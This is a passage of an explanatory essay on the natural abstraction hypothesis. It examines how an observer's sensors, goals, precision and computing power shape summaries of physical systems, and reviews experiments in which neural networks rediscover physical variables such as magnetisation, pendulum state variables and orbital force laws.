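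Some mixtures are useful, though. Whether water flows smoothly through a pipe or becomes turbulent depends on its density times its speed times the width of the pipe, divided by its viscosity. Engineers call this mixture the Reynolds number, and it matters more for predicting turbulence than any of the four quantities in it. It fits Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions form a discrete set, because slightly changing the power to which one of the quantities is raised would make it much less useful. The physics of fluids determines the right powers, but only for someone who asks about turbulence. Someone who asks how heavy the full pipe is needs the water's density but not its viscosity.

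### Pressure or the position of one particle

In a published conversation with Wentworth, Martín Soto, another researcher in AI alignment, suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction because people care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it. Wentworth disagreed. He said that the particle's position is part of the later state of the gas, and that unless the earlier and later times are very close, pressure, temperature and volume summarise the information the earlier state gives about the later one. Soto replied that pressure gives no information about where the particle is, so tracking pressure wouldn't help.

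They were both right. A summary has to keep everything relevant, but it may also keep things that aren't. As Wentworth said, pressure, temperature and volume leave out nothing that would help you find the particle much later. But by then the particle is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, whatever the pressure, so you only need to know where the box is.

Wentworth's condition about time matters too. In still air, an oxygen molecule diffuses at about 0.2 square centimetres per second, so in a hundredth of a second it typically moves about 0.6 millimetres in any given direction. In a box one centimetre wide, its position a hundredth of a second ago is therefore still a good guide to its position now. Temperature and pressure also help, because they affect how quickly it diffuses. After a few seconds, its old position is useless. Someone who wants a short-term forecast for one molecule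 should therefore track its three position coordinates, which no engineer would include in a description of the gas.

Wentworth then argued that observers can't simply pick which macrostates to track. Their observations limit what they can distinguish, and they can only choose to discard more information. Because of chaos, an observer would need extremely precise measurements to predict one particle's position much later. Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on an observer's sensors, since different sensors make different distinctions possible. They may also depend on goals, if a natural abstraction means a summary for one particular variable instead of for everything the observer can detect. Wentworth said this all sounded right.

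This is a significant concession, because in 2021 he had described information at a distance as a feature of the universe more than of any observer. If the summary depends on sensors, we need some facts about observers as well as physics to determine it.

### Once someone has chosen what to measure

Shalizi and Moore think macrostates are partly subjective, because they depend on what we can observe, and partly objective, because they depend on the system's dynamics. They object to a purely subjective view because becoming sufficiently ignorant of an ice cube does not make it melt. They also object to a purely objective view, pointing out that physicists successfully describe the same fluid at several levels.

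Shalizi and Moore start with whatever an observer has chosen to measure. They group together possible histories of measurements that give the same probabilities for all future measurements, and call these groups causal states. The current causal state predicts future measurements as well as the whole history does, and any other grouping that predicts equally well must divide the histories at least as finely. The causal states also form a Markov chain. They propose that good macrostates are causal states.

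In one example, an object moves at constant velocity and an observer measures only its position. The latest position isn't enough to predict the next, but the last two are, because they give the velocity. The procedure therefore adds velocity to the description even if the observer had never thought of it. Similarly, a ferromagnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it was exposed to before, but its present magnetisation can replace that history in the description. An observer who started with only fields and responses would therefore be led to the magnetisation, which is the order parameter.

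The procedure can also remove variables. In a nematic liquid crystal, rod-shaped molecules line up along an axis, but its two opposite directions are physically the same. If an observer recorded them as different, the direction recorded would be random, so the procedure would merge them. Shalizi and Moore also imagine measuring the pressure and internal energy of a litre of gas at standard temperature once a year. Neither measurement would help predict the next year's readings, so the procedure would discard both variables.

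They use a cubic centimetre of argon to compare levels of description. If its temperature, pressure and number of atoms are fixed, the only macrovariable that can fluctuate is its internal energy. Specifying that energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9, or 87%, are relevant to the future at steps of one millisecond. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10^20 bits, and only half of them are relevant to the future at steps of one nanosecond. A larger share of the macrostate's information is therefore relevant to the future, even though each of its steps is a million times longer.

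But this doesn't make energy the only correct description of argon. Hydrodynamics tracks local densities, while thermodynamics tracks totals, and each works well for different questions. As Shalizi and Moore write, "Nature has no preferred questions." Their method doesn't solve the mixture problem either. If you already have the pressure and volume of an ideal gas, you can complete the description with either the temperature or the number of molecules. Both give the same macrostates, so the choice is a matter of convenience.

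Shalizi and Moore can't explain why, if all questions are on a par, temperature helps to answer so many of them. Other variables are much less widely useful. The axis of a liquid crystal, for example, is no use for describing an antiferromagnet. Energy conservation seems to explain at least part of this difference. Nearly any two systems in contact can exchange energy until their temperatures match, so temperature affects what happens in a huge range of systems. Wentworth's hypothesis goes further than Shalizi and Moore's theory here, because it predicts that some variables will be reusable in this way.

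Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, tries to measure how well an abstraction serves many questions. He compares the answers for the real system with those for the most random system consistent with the abstraction, then averages the differences over a set of questions. The smaller the average, the less the abstraction "leaks". A frictionless plane is a good abstraction as long as friction hardly affects the answers you want. Millidge argues informally that some abstractions do well on many questions because interactions between many random parts preserve certain kinds of information and lose the rest. But someone has to decide how much weight each question gets in the average. If most of the weight went to questions about where single molecules would be in a hundredth of a second, a description using only pressure and temperature would score badly.

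### Observers who can build new senses

Wentworth accepted that abstractions depend on sensors but argued that capable observers would still end up with much the same ones. He compared their situation to a game in which you learn how to win only near the end. Until then, it helps to gather information, collect resources and build tools that would be useful for almost any goal. An observer in this position will learn many abstractions and be able to pick up others when it needs them. Soto gave the example of people who can't see infrared but build thermal cameras. As two observers extend their senses like this, they should be able to measure more and more of the same things. Soto found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments for it.

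A later post, *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues more forcefully against convergence. It claims that observers share abstractions almost entirely because they are alike in their senses, surroundings, physical limits and goals. To isolate the effect of goals, it describes a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels that starts in a random pattern. Two players see the same grid and must use short programs. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the middle. The post predicts that the first player will form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle".

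That prediction is plausible, but the game is a poor test of Wentworth's hypothesis. The starting pixels are random and don't affect one another, so no part of the grid gives any information about another part. Under his theory, the grid would have no natural abstraction except a constant. The game does show that goals can produce useful concepts where the world supplies none, which suggests that some human concepts may have the same origin. To test the hypothesis, the players would need a grid with its own structure, such as that of a cold magnet, and goals unrelated to that structure.

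*Abstractions are not Natural* also discusses the dance that honeybees use to tell each other where flowers are. It took years of study to work out what the dance meant, and only people who wanted to understand bees did so, though defenders might say that the bees' concept is easy to grasp once someone describes it. In a reply under the post, a defender of the hypothesis agrees that observers with very different senses need greater capabilities before they converge. He doesn't require them to have similar goals, as long as their goals and environment reward general-purpose capability and they achieve it. He says that a lack of convergence between such observers when their goals differ would be one of the clearest signs that the hypothesis is false.

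That condition could make the hypothesis impossible to refute. According to the same reply, a fully general observer must be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions in an environment. If an observer fails to pick up an abstraction, a defender can say the observer wasn't general enough. Testing the hypothesis would require measuring generality another way, such as by performance on unfamiliar tasks, and then checking whether the observers that score highly share more abstractions.

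### What each choice puts at risk

The choice of variables is the least serious of the three problems, and it mainly counts against the claim that summaries involve no choice. Physical interactions favour dividing a system by place, even if they occasionally allow two local descriptions. Dividing by place is also unlikely to stop observers from converging on the same summaries, since every known observer has sense organs or instruments in particular places.

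The choice of distance is a bigger problem for the claim that the summary involves no choices. Where there is a wide gap between fragile and sturdy information, many distances give the same summary. Without that gap, an observer who looks a little further gets a different summary, and nothing in the dynamics makes either summary wrong. This also weakens the case that observers would converge on the same summary, because a creature that lived for a microsecond and one that lived for a million years would have good reason to track different things.

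The choice of question is the main threat to convergence, because observers who agree on all the physics can still use different summaries if they want to predict different things. Wentworth's answer covers only observers with enough general capability and reason to use it. Mixtures are a milder problem, since observers who use different mixtures may still be able to translate between them.

These choices are compatible with the choice-relative sense, in which the dynamics determine the summary once someone has chosen the variables, distance and question. Shalizi and Moore's theorem makes this precise for predictions over time. Anyone who starts with the same measurements of the same system should arrive at the same causal states, whatever they hoped to find.

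## How precision and computing power shape the summary

Two observers with the same senses and the same question can differ in how precisely they measure and how much they can calculate. If better instruments or faster computers led to different summaries, many human concepts might reflect only human limits.

Soares explains why this shouldn't happen with a gas. Suppose someone numbers the molecules in a box and wants to predict the velocity of molecule 57 after a long time. A beginner's predictions improve as she learns physics, until she reaches the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the spread of velocities that follows from the average energy per molecule. After that, she can do better only by measuring the starting state almost perfectly and simulating every collision. Extra intelligence short of that doesn't help her, because there is no second, slightly subtler quantity than energy that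 would make the prediction a little better. Like Wentworth, Soares concludes that even a superintelligence would have to use energy or something equivalent.

### Thirteen collisions

The width of the plateau depends on how fast errors grow. In air at room temperature and pressure, a molecule travels about 67 nanometres between collisions, or 180 times its own diameter. A small error in its direction puts its predicted position at the next collision off by 67 nanometres times the error in radians. A position error of one diameter, 0.37 nanometres, can turn a head-on collision into a miss. Each collision therefore multiplies the error in direction by about 180, far more than the doubling in Wentworth's billiard-ball example.

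Collisions occur about 0.14 nanoseconds apart. An error of 10^-30 grows to order one after about 13 collisions, or 2 nanoseconds, making the forecast useless. Each further decimal place of precision extends the forecast by only about 0.06 nanoseconds.

| Starting error in direction | Collisions before the forecast fails | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 1.3 | 0.2 nanoseconds |
| 10^-16 (ordinary computer arithmetic) | 7 | 1 nanosecond |
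| 10^-30 | 13 | 2 nanoseconds |
| 10^-1,000 | 443 | 64 nanoseconds |
| 10^-1,000,000 | 443,000 | 64 microseconds |

You would need about 16 billion decimal places to forecast one second ahead, so an observer with 10 billion would do no better at it than an observer with 10.

Even the first rows of the table are optimistic because of quantum mechanics. The uncertainty principle limits how precisely a molecule can have both a position and a direction. Even in the best case, its sideways position at the next collision is uncertain by about 0.6 nanometres, more than its diameter. No measurement could supply 30 decimal places, so the far edge of the plateau is unreachable for a real gas.

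This strongly supports convergence, but only for a question about one molecule after a long wait, in a gas with no conserved quantities beyond the usual few. Soares doesn't extend this conclusion to everyday concepts. He hopes that concepts like "window" are messier relatives of energy, but he guesses that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a huge number of abstractions. The ones a mind used would then depend heavily on how it was built and trained.

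### A permutation that hides everything

The gas argument is about predictions that fail for lack of precision. Predictions can also fail because the calculation is too long. Mutual information, the measure used in the Telephone Theorem and natural latents, does not reflect the length of the calculation.

The extreme case is a one-way permutation, a kind of function that Chan, Lang and Jenner raised as an objection to Wentworth. It reorders all the strings of a given length in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. The usual candidate takes a prime p and a suitable base g, and sends each number x from 1 to p − 1 to the remainder when g^x is divided by p. With p = 11 and g = 2, the numbers 1 to 10 go to 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. Every number appears exactly once, so the output determines the input, and with only ten numbers you can find x by checking the list. With a prime of about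 600 digits, computing the output takes a few thousand multiplications, but no known method could recover x on an ordinary computer in any reasonable time.

The scrambled version of a random n-bit string still carries all n bits of information about the original, but someone who has only the scrambled version can do little better than guess the original string.

Nobody has proved that one-way permutations exist, although much of modern cryptography assumes that something like them does. Whether a permutation is one-way also depends on what kind of computer the observer has. In 1994 Peter Shor published a method that a large quantum computer could use to reverse the example above.

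### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that does take account of what an observer can compute. They start with a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Each rule f takes an observation x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible value y of the thing to be predicted. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best rule in the set:

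H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity when the rules receive no observation. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

Xu and colleagues require that the observer can always ignore the observation, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls it an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information".

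Processing a record can increase its usable information. Suppose a record lists the results of two fair coin tosses, and an observer who can read only one entry must say whether they match. The mutual information between the record and the answer is one bit, but the usable information is zero because neither result alone helps the observer. Replacing the first entry with "match" or "no match" preserves all the information in the record, since you can work out the first result from the new entry and the second result. But the observer can now read the answer, so the usable information is one bit.

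Decryption can greatly increase the information a reader can use. Xu and colleagues point out that when the encryption key is public, a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher, has as much mutual information with its subject as the plain text does. But a reader who can't break the cipher gets almost nothing from the message until someone decrypts it. Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on direction. If h is a one-way function, x provides a great deal of usable information about h(x), but h(x) provides very little about x.

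Processing can make existing information easier to use. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, but *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more accurately that the inequality, a theorem about mutual information, remains true.

This matters for the Telephone Theorem, whose proof relies on information never increasing from one layer to the next, because usable information can increase. Light from a landscape produces only a blur on bare photographic film. With a lens in front, the film records a picture, even though the light has passed through one more layer. For observers with limited abilities, usable information may therefore not level off with distance, and a nearby observer may have less of it than a distant one.

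Limited computing power also helps Wentworth's argument by removing an apparent need for outside noise to explain why the list of quantities is short. Chaos alone erases no information in an undisturbed classical gas, but no observer who could be built would be able to extract the starting positions from the gas an hour later. The list of usable quantities is therefore short even without noise. The drawback is that this list describes the observer as well as the gas.

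### Structure that depends on the time available

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, split what an observer finds in data into structure and noise. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. They then choose the program P that minimises

(length of P in bits) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X)).

The second term is the number of bits needed to specify the data once you have the program. Finzi and colleagues call this the time-bounded entropy of the data, and they call the length of the best program its "epiplexity". Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any other.

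The same is nearly true of pseudorandom numbers, which a computer generates from a short random seed. If a good generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, the output's ordinary entropy is at most 128 bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer who lacks the seed and has a realistic time limit, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero, which makes it pure noise to that observer.

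Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once by a fixed rule. A cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, which makes these systems as local as any in physics. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under three rules.

| Rule | New value of a cell | What the models learned |
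|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Everything, quickly |
| 30 | 1 if exactly one of these is true: the left neighbour is 1; the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Nothing |
| 54 | Flipped if either neighbour is 1 | More and more, with more computing |

The three rules are about equally short, so locality and simplicity do not determine how much structure a limited observer will find. But the result for rule 30 depends as much on the models as on the rule, because the models had to produce the final row directly. Any computer that applies the rule one step at a time can instantly make the 3,072 updates needed to take a row of 64 cells through 48 steps.

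For rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that produced the final row directly with models that wrote out intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity at first grew as computing power increased. Finzi and colleagues think these models were learning the regular ways in which small patterns travel along the row and collide under this rule. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because those models had learned the rule itself.

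This is the clearest case of a more capable observer dropping the summaries that a weaker one needs. The evidence is indirect because epiplexity measures how much a model has learned, not what it has learned. Finzi and colleagues also regard the case as unusual. For natural data and realistic computing budgets, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure, since no short exact rule is within reach.

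An observer's prior knowledge matters as well as its speed. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated price histories can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code.

### Wolfram and the second law

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. In *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Stephen Wolfram attributes the law to computational irreducibility, meaning that we can't find out what some processes will do much faster than by running them, and to the limited computing power of observers like us. In his view, the molecules' motion looks random to us because we can't do the calculation that would reveal its order. In an account published by the Wolfram Institute, he adds that other observers, or we ourselves with future technology, might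 see things differently.

Physicists already have one technology of this kind, the spin echo, which Erwin Hahn discovered in 1950. The nuclei of atoms in a magnetic field act like tiny rotating magnets, and if they all start in step they produce a signal. They rotate at slightly different speeds, so they soon fall out of step and the signal vanishes. A radio pulse can then flip them so that the fastest are behind the slowest. When the fast ones catch up, the signal returns. Someone who knew only that the total magnetisation had fallen to zero would not have predicted the signal's return.

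The same trick would not work on air. Even if you could reverse every molecule's velocity to 30 decimal places, the gas would retrace its past for only about two nanoseconds before the errors grew too large. Wolfram's other observers are therefore not a practical possibility for gases.

Limited computing power seems an incomplete explanation of the second law. Shalizi and Moore's ice cube melts whether or not anyone can calculate the motion of its molecules. The motion of a gas is also just as hard to calculate backwards as forwards, so irreducibility alone doesn't explain why entropy was lower yesterday. Even if limited observers can prepare only simple starting states, such as gas held behind a partition, that wouldn't explain why the Sun, which nobody prepared, is also far from equilibrium. Wolfram's account is more convincing about why observers describe gases by temperature and pressure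 than about why heat flows from hot things to cold ones.

### Levels that predict themselves

James Crutchfield and others have worked since 1989 on a theory that derives its levels of description from a system's behaviour. The theory's basic units are the causal states that Shalizi and Moore use as macrostates. A system's causal states, together with the probabilities of moving between them, form its "epsilon-machine", the smallest model that predicts the system's behaviour as accurately as its full history allows.

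Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use these machines to say when a coarse description is self-contained. They compare a microscopic process X with a macroscopic process Z computed from it, and define three conditions:

- Informational closure: the past of X is no better than the past of Z for predicting the future of Z.
- Causal closure: the differences in the past of X that matter for the future of Z are all visible in the past of Z.
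- Computational closure: the causal states of Z are a coarse-graining of the causal states of X.

Their model is software. Its results don't depend on the fine details of the hardware, as in Wentworth's example of typing "4+3" into a computer.

A simpler example is a person who wanders around six rooms arranged in a ring, numbered 1 to 6, and tosses a coin at each step to decide which way to go. Recording only whether the room number is odd or even gives a closed description, because it changes at every step. Recording only whether the person is in rooms 1 to 3 or rooms 4 to 6 does not. Someone in room 2 can't leave the first half on the next step, while someone in room 1 or 3 has an even chance of doing so, and a record of which half the person was in at each step doesn't always show which room they are in now.

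Rosas and colleagues prove that the first two conditions are equivalent, and that both imply the third when Z depends only on the present state of X. The third doesn't imply the first two, because a description can be computationally closed and still omit microscopic details that would help predict it.

Informational closure gives a general form of Soares's plateau. If Z is closed and you care only about Z, finer measurements of X don't help you. This depends on the system and the chosen description, not on the observer's abilities. But a system can have many closed descriptions. In the ring of rooms, merging each room with the one opposite also gives a closed description, as does keeping all six separate. Descriptions that never change or that record only random noise are closed too. Rosas and colleagues treat these two kinds as equivalent, since neither involves any real computation, and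 arrange the remaining levels in a hierarchy from fine to coarse. That removes some useless levels but doesn't pick out one that everyone should use. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, also questions how closure relates to novelty, another common definition of emergence.

Closure doesn't remove the problem of computing power either, because the definitions use exact probabilities and ignore the computation needed to find them. Suppose a computer prints pseudorandom bits. Its software is closed, so knowing about the electrons in its chips won't help you predict the next bit. After enough output, the earlier bits usually determine the seed and therefore everything that follows. The epsilon-machine then has a separate causal state for each possible position in the sequence. An observer who can't recover the seed can do no better than treat the bits as coin tosses, which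 have only one causal state. So the system's own predictive states are the ones an observer with unlimited computing power would use.

Li argues that finite memory, computing power and energy force every physical agent to coarse-grain. That would explain why all agents use summaries, but not why agents with different limits should use the same ones. Greenspan and colleagues draw a related distinction between physics and neural networks. A physical theory ignores detail below a cutoff because that detail doesn't affect what is being studied, whereas a neural network's cutoff may reflect only its finite resources.

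### Weather and ciphers

Weather is chaotic, like a gas, but it has no plateau at the scale of a few days. Faster computers and better data have steadily extended useful forecasts, by about a day per decade according to a 2015 review by Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet. Errors grow much more slowly in weather than in a gas. Errors at the molecular level in air multiply by 180 every 0.14 nanoseconds, while errors in the position of a large storm take a day or more to double. An extra decimal place in the starting data can therefore add days of warning, although small eddies spoil a forecast much faster than large storms do. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this limits detailed forecasts to a few weeks, however good the data.

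Beyond that limit, the weather also has a plateau. Finzi and colleagues note that an observer who can't predict a chaotic system's exact state can still learn how often each kind of state occurs. For weather, these long-run frequencies are the climate. Two forecasters with very different computers should agree about how much rain to expect on an average day next July, but perhaps only the one with the more powerful computer can make use of the position of a particular front next Thursday.

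With ciphers, more computing power can reveal the extra structure gradually or all at once. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, but a codebreaker doesn't have to try them all. Counting letters reveals the common ones, then short words, and then the rest, so more of the message becomes readable with each step. A good modern cipher can't be broken gradually like this. DES, which the US government adopted in 1977, has about 7 × 10^16 keys. Someone who could try a thousandth of them had one chance in a thousand of reading a message and otherwise learned almost nothing. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours.

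An observer in 1977 would therefore have been on a plateau much like that of the gas, able to record little about an intercepted message except its length, its source and when it was sent. Twenty-one years later, an observer could also record the message's subject, its author's intentions and perhaps a list of names, although its physical properties had not changed. The forecaster with the better computer has a similar advantage. She can still average her detailed map to recover the coarse one, just as the codebreaker can still count the letters. In both cases, the more capable observer can keep all of the weaker one's summary and add to it.

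## Whether learning machines recover the variables of physics

Since 2016, researchers have trained neural networks on data about magnets, pendulums and orbits without supplying the standard variables, then examined what the networks learned. If physics largely determines which summaries are useful, the networks should repeatedly learn variables such as magnetisation, angle and force.

A network can recover the physicist's variables to different degrees. A swinging pendulum has two, usually its angle and angular velocity. A network might find two variables that lack some of the information in these, such as kinetic and potential energy, which don't show which side of the vertical the pendulum is on or which way it is moving. It might instead recover the same information in different coordinates, such as the sum and difference of the angle and angular velocity. Or it might recover the angle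 and angular velocity themselves, apart from a change of units.

### Order parameters from snapshots

Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, trained a neural network on snapshots of the Ising magnet, each labelled as above or below the critical temperature. Each of the network's 100 hidden units was connected to every spin, so nothing in the design indicated which spins were neighbours. On new snapshots, the network identified the phase 94% of the time for a 10 by 10 grid and up to 99% for a 40 by 40 grid. To find out how it did this, Carrasquilla and Melko trained a version with three hidden units. After training, the input to each unit was roughly a linear function of the magnetisation.

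The larger network, trained only on the square grid, also worked on a triangular one, where each spin has six neighbours instead of four. It estimated the critical temperature at 3.636, against an exact value of 3.641. But its training labels had already identified the two phases and the boundary between them on the square grid.

In *Unsupervised learning of phase transitions*, Wetzel (2017) used a variational autoencoder without labels. This network compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. He trained it on 50,000 snapshots of a 28 by 28 grid, allowing one number per snapshot. For the ferromagnet, that number was almost proportional to the magnetisation. For the antiferromagnet, it tracked the alternating chessboard pattern, which a physicist who averages over blocks has to know in advance. Wetzel chose how many numbers to allow by trial and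 error, but when he allowed two for the ferromagnet, the second stayed close to zero.

Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the spins that varies most between snapshots, did slightly better than the autoencoder. At temperature 2.0, the average squared magnetisation is about 0.83, so the plain sum of the spins accounts for about 83% of the variation in the snapshots. Almost any method that looks for large shared variation will therefore find it. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, notes that the first principal component matches the magnetisation in most simple spin models.

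Other order parameters are harder to find. *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters* (2017) applied the same analysis to a simplified relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force. The principal components indicated a phase transition but had no correlation with the order parameter physicists use to describe it. That order parameter is a product of many variables along a line through the grid.

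Carrasquilla and Melko had a similar result with the model behind the doughnut example, in which the numbers around every small square multiply to +1. Their original network could tell these states from random ones no better than by guessing. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the grid, got every case right. But when they tested it on altered snapshots, they found that it used only the small squares and not the loops around the doughnut. The squares were enough to tell the states apart, so the network could do the task without learning the bit stored in the loops.

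### A network that learned to coarse-grain

The natural abstraction hypothesis is about information that matters far away, which is neither a phase label nor a reconstruction. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, trained a network to find exactly this kind of information. They divided a grid into a small region V, a buffer around it and the environment E beyond the buffer. The network computed a few two-valued variables H from V, and they adjusted its weights to maximise

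I(H; E),

the mutual information between H and the environment. The buffer kept H from simply recording details shared with the region's immediate neighbours. H is therefore a summary in the sense used throughout, except that its length is fixed in advance and it has to keep as much relevant information as it can in that space.

When the network summarized a two by two block of spins in the Ising magnet with a single variable, it gave all four spins equal weight, recovering the block averaging used in renormalization. Koch-Janusz and Ringel repeated the procedure up to four times on 128 by 128 grids. Magnets below a certain temperature came to look colder, and those above it came to look hotter. That temperature was within 1% of the exact critical value. They estimated the exponent for the correlation length at 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact value of 1.

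Their second example, the dimer model, was less obvious. Rods cover a grid so that each rod joins two neighbouring sites and every site belongs to exactly one rod. At large scales, the important variables are quantities that behave like the two components of an electric field, rather than the rods themselves. Physicists find these quantities through a mathematical mapping, but the network found them from samples alone. With two variables, it learned one component and the sum of both, which is the same information in different coordinates. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of spins that strongly tended to align with each other but had no connection to the rods, and the network gave these spins no weight.

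Even with the same physics and the same type of network, the variables depended on the training objective. This type of network is usually trained to reproduce the probabilities of whole configurations. Koch-Janusz and Ringel report that on the dimer model this produced patterns orthogonal to the right ones. That makes sense, because a network trained to reproduce everything in a region has to record local detail, however little that detail reveals about the rest of the grid. The experiment supports Wentworth's view of what to look for, but it doesn't show that a network with some other task would find it.

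### State variables from video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, started from raw video of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. Their method had three steps:

1. Train a network to predict the next two frames from the last two, passing the information through a narrow layer. A single frame has 49,152 numbers but doesn't show how fast anything is moving.
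2. Estimate how many independent variables the narrow layer contains. If you double the distance from a typical point, the number of other points within that distance doubles on a line, quadruples on a surface and grows by a factor of 2^d in d dimensions.
3. Train a second network to compress the narrow layer into exactly that number of variables.

The published counts were correct for every system with a known answer, but only after rounding to the nearest even number. The unrounded estimates in Chen and colleagues' appendix are less impressive.

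| System | True number | Estimate | Nearest whole number | Nearest even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2 | 2 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 5 | 4 |
| Swing stick (a desk toy with two linked arms) | 4 | 4.89 | 5 | 4 |
| Double pendulum with a spring for one arm | 6 | 5.34 | 5 | 6 |

Chen and colleagues rounded to even numbers because positions and velocities come in pairs. That is a fact about mechanics, so their claim to have used no prior knowledge of the physics is too strong. Ordinary rounding gives five variables for each of the last three systems. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reports better unrounded estimates from a later method, 4.02 for the rigid double pendulum and 6.00 for the elastic one. In the same paper's tests, the older method gave 3.52 and 4.46 for these systems, and 4.46 would round to 4 instead of 6.

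To check whether the learned variables contained the information in the standard ones, Chen and colleagues trained another small network to predict the standard variables from the learned ones. For the rigid double pendulum, its errors were about 10 degrees for each arm's angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two angular velocities. These errors were much smaller than those obtained using the first four principal components of the narrow layer, but the match was still rough.

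According to Columbia Engineering (2022), two of the program's four variables loosely corresponded to the angles of the arms, but the researchers could not identify the other two, even after trying velocities, energies and various combinations. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables themselves were different. Hod Lipson, who directs the laboratory, had wondered whether intelligent aliens would discover the same laws of physics, and Columbia Engineering concludes that there are alternative ways to describe the universe.

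The differences between runs are weak evidence against natural abstractions. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction, which is equally possible from any reversible recoding of the variables that the network can represent. We would therefore expect different coordinates even if every run had found the same information. A better test would be to try to calculate one run's variables from another's.

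Extra constraints make the learned variables more recognisable. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that the variables formed a disorganised space unless the training also rewarded smoothness. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* likewise obtained variables that changed continuously over time. For the single pendulum, one of these variables fell as the pendulum's angle rose. Researchers chose the smoothness constraint, but they had a physical reason, since a pendulum's angle doesn't jump.

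### Kepler or Newton

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn this force law. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems that were not in its training data.

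They then trained it a little further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. A learner that already organised orbits by Newtonian variables should need few examples. But the predicted forces were inaccurate, and the formulas that best fitted them did not resemble Newton's law. Different samples of solar systems also produced different formulas.

Many researchers test for a variable by trying to read it off a network's internal activity, as Chen and colleagues did with their learned variables. Vafa and colleagues point out that many different variables may be readable in this way, and the test doesn't show which of them the network uses. They test how the network generalises instead. They train it on many small artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the system, then check whether it gives matching answers to inputs that share a state.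 Networks trained on the board game Othello tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, instead of by the full board. Knowing the legal moves is enough to predict one move ahead, but it leaves out details of the board that matter later.

The orbit result is less damaging to the hypothesis than it first looks, because the training task could be done without using forces. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another because it is very small, so each simulated planet moved in an almost perfect ellipse around its sun. Kepler's description predicts these orbits as well as Newton's does.

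In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. After training on 20 billion of these codes, it had only partly learned this. The best linear readout of position from the codes explained 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit appeared as a set of fuzzy clusters. In smaller experiments with sine waves, halving the number of bins cut the unexplained share by a factor of about 2.5, a slightly larger reduction than doubling the data produced.

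Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, which stopped small errors from building up. They then varied how much of an orbit the network received as input. It fitted an ellipse and continued the curve when given a long stretch of past positions, but developed an internal representation of the force when given only the most recent ones.

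The two descriptions contain the same information here. The sun's mass was the same for every simulated orbit, so a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse. Conversely, you can recover the position and velocity from the ellipse, the planet's place on it and the direction of travel. How much of the past the network received determined which coordinates it used. Newton's law needs only the present position and velocity, which two closely spaced positions supply, and limiting the network to the recent past built this fact into its design. Locality in time is a very general assumption that isn't specific to gravity, but Liu and colleagues had to supply it because the network given a longer history did not learn it from the orbits.

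### Wentworth's own tests

Wentworth planned a more direct test in 2021. He would simulate a system, calculate which information about one part was relevant to distant parts, and check whether that information was low-dimensional and matched human concepts. He would then train various networks on the system and see whether they learned the same summaries.

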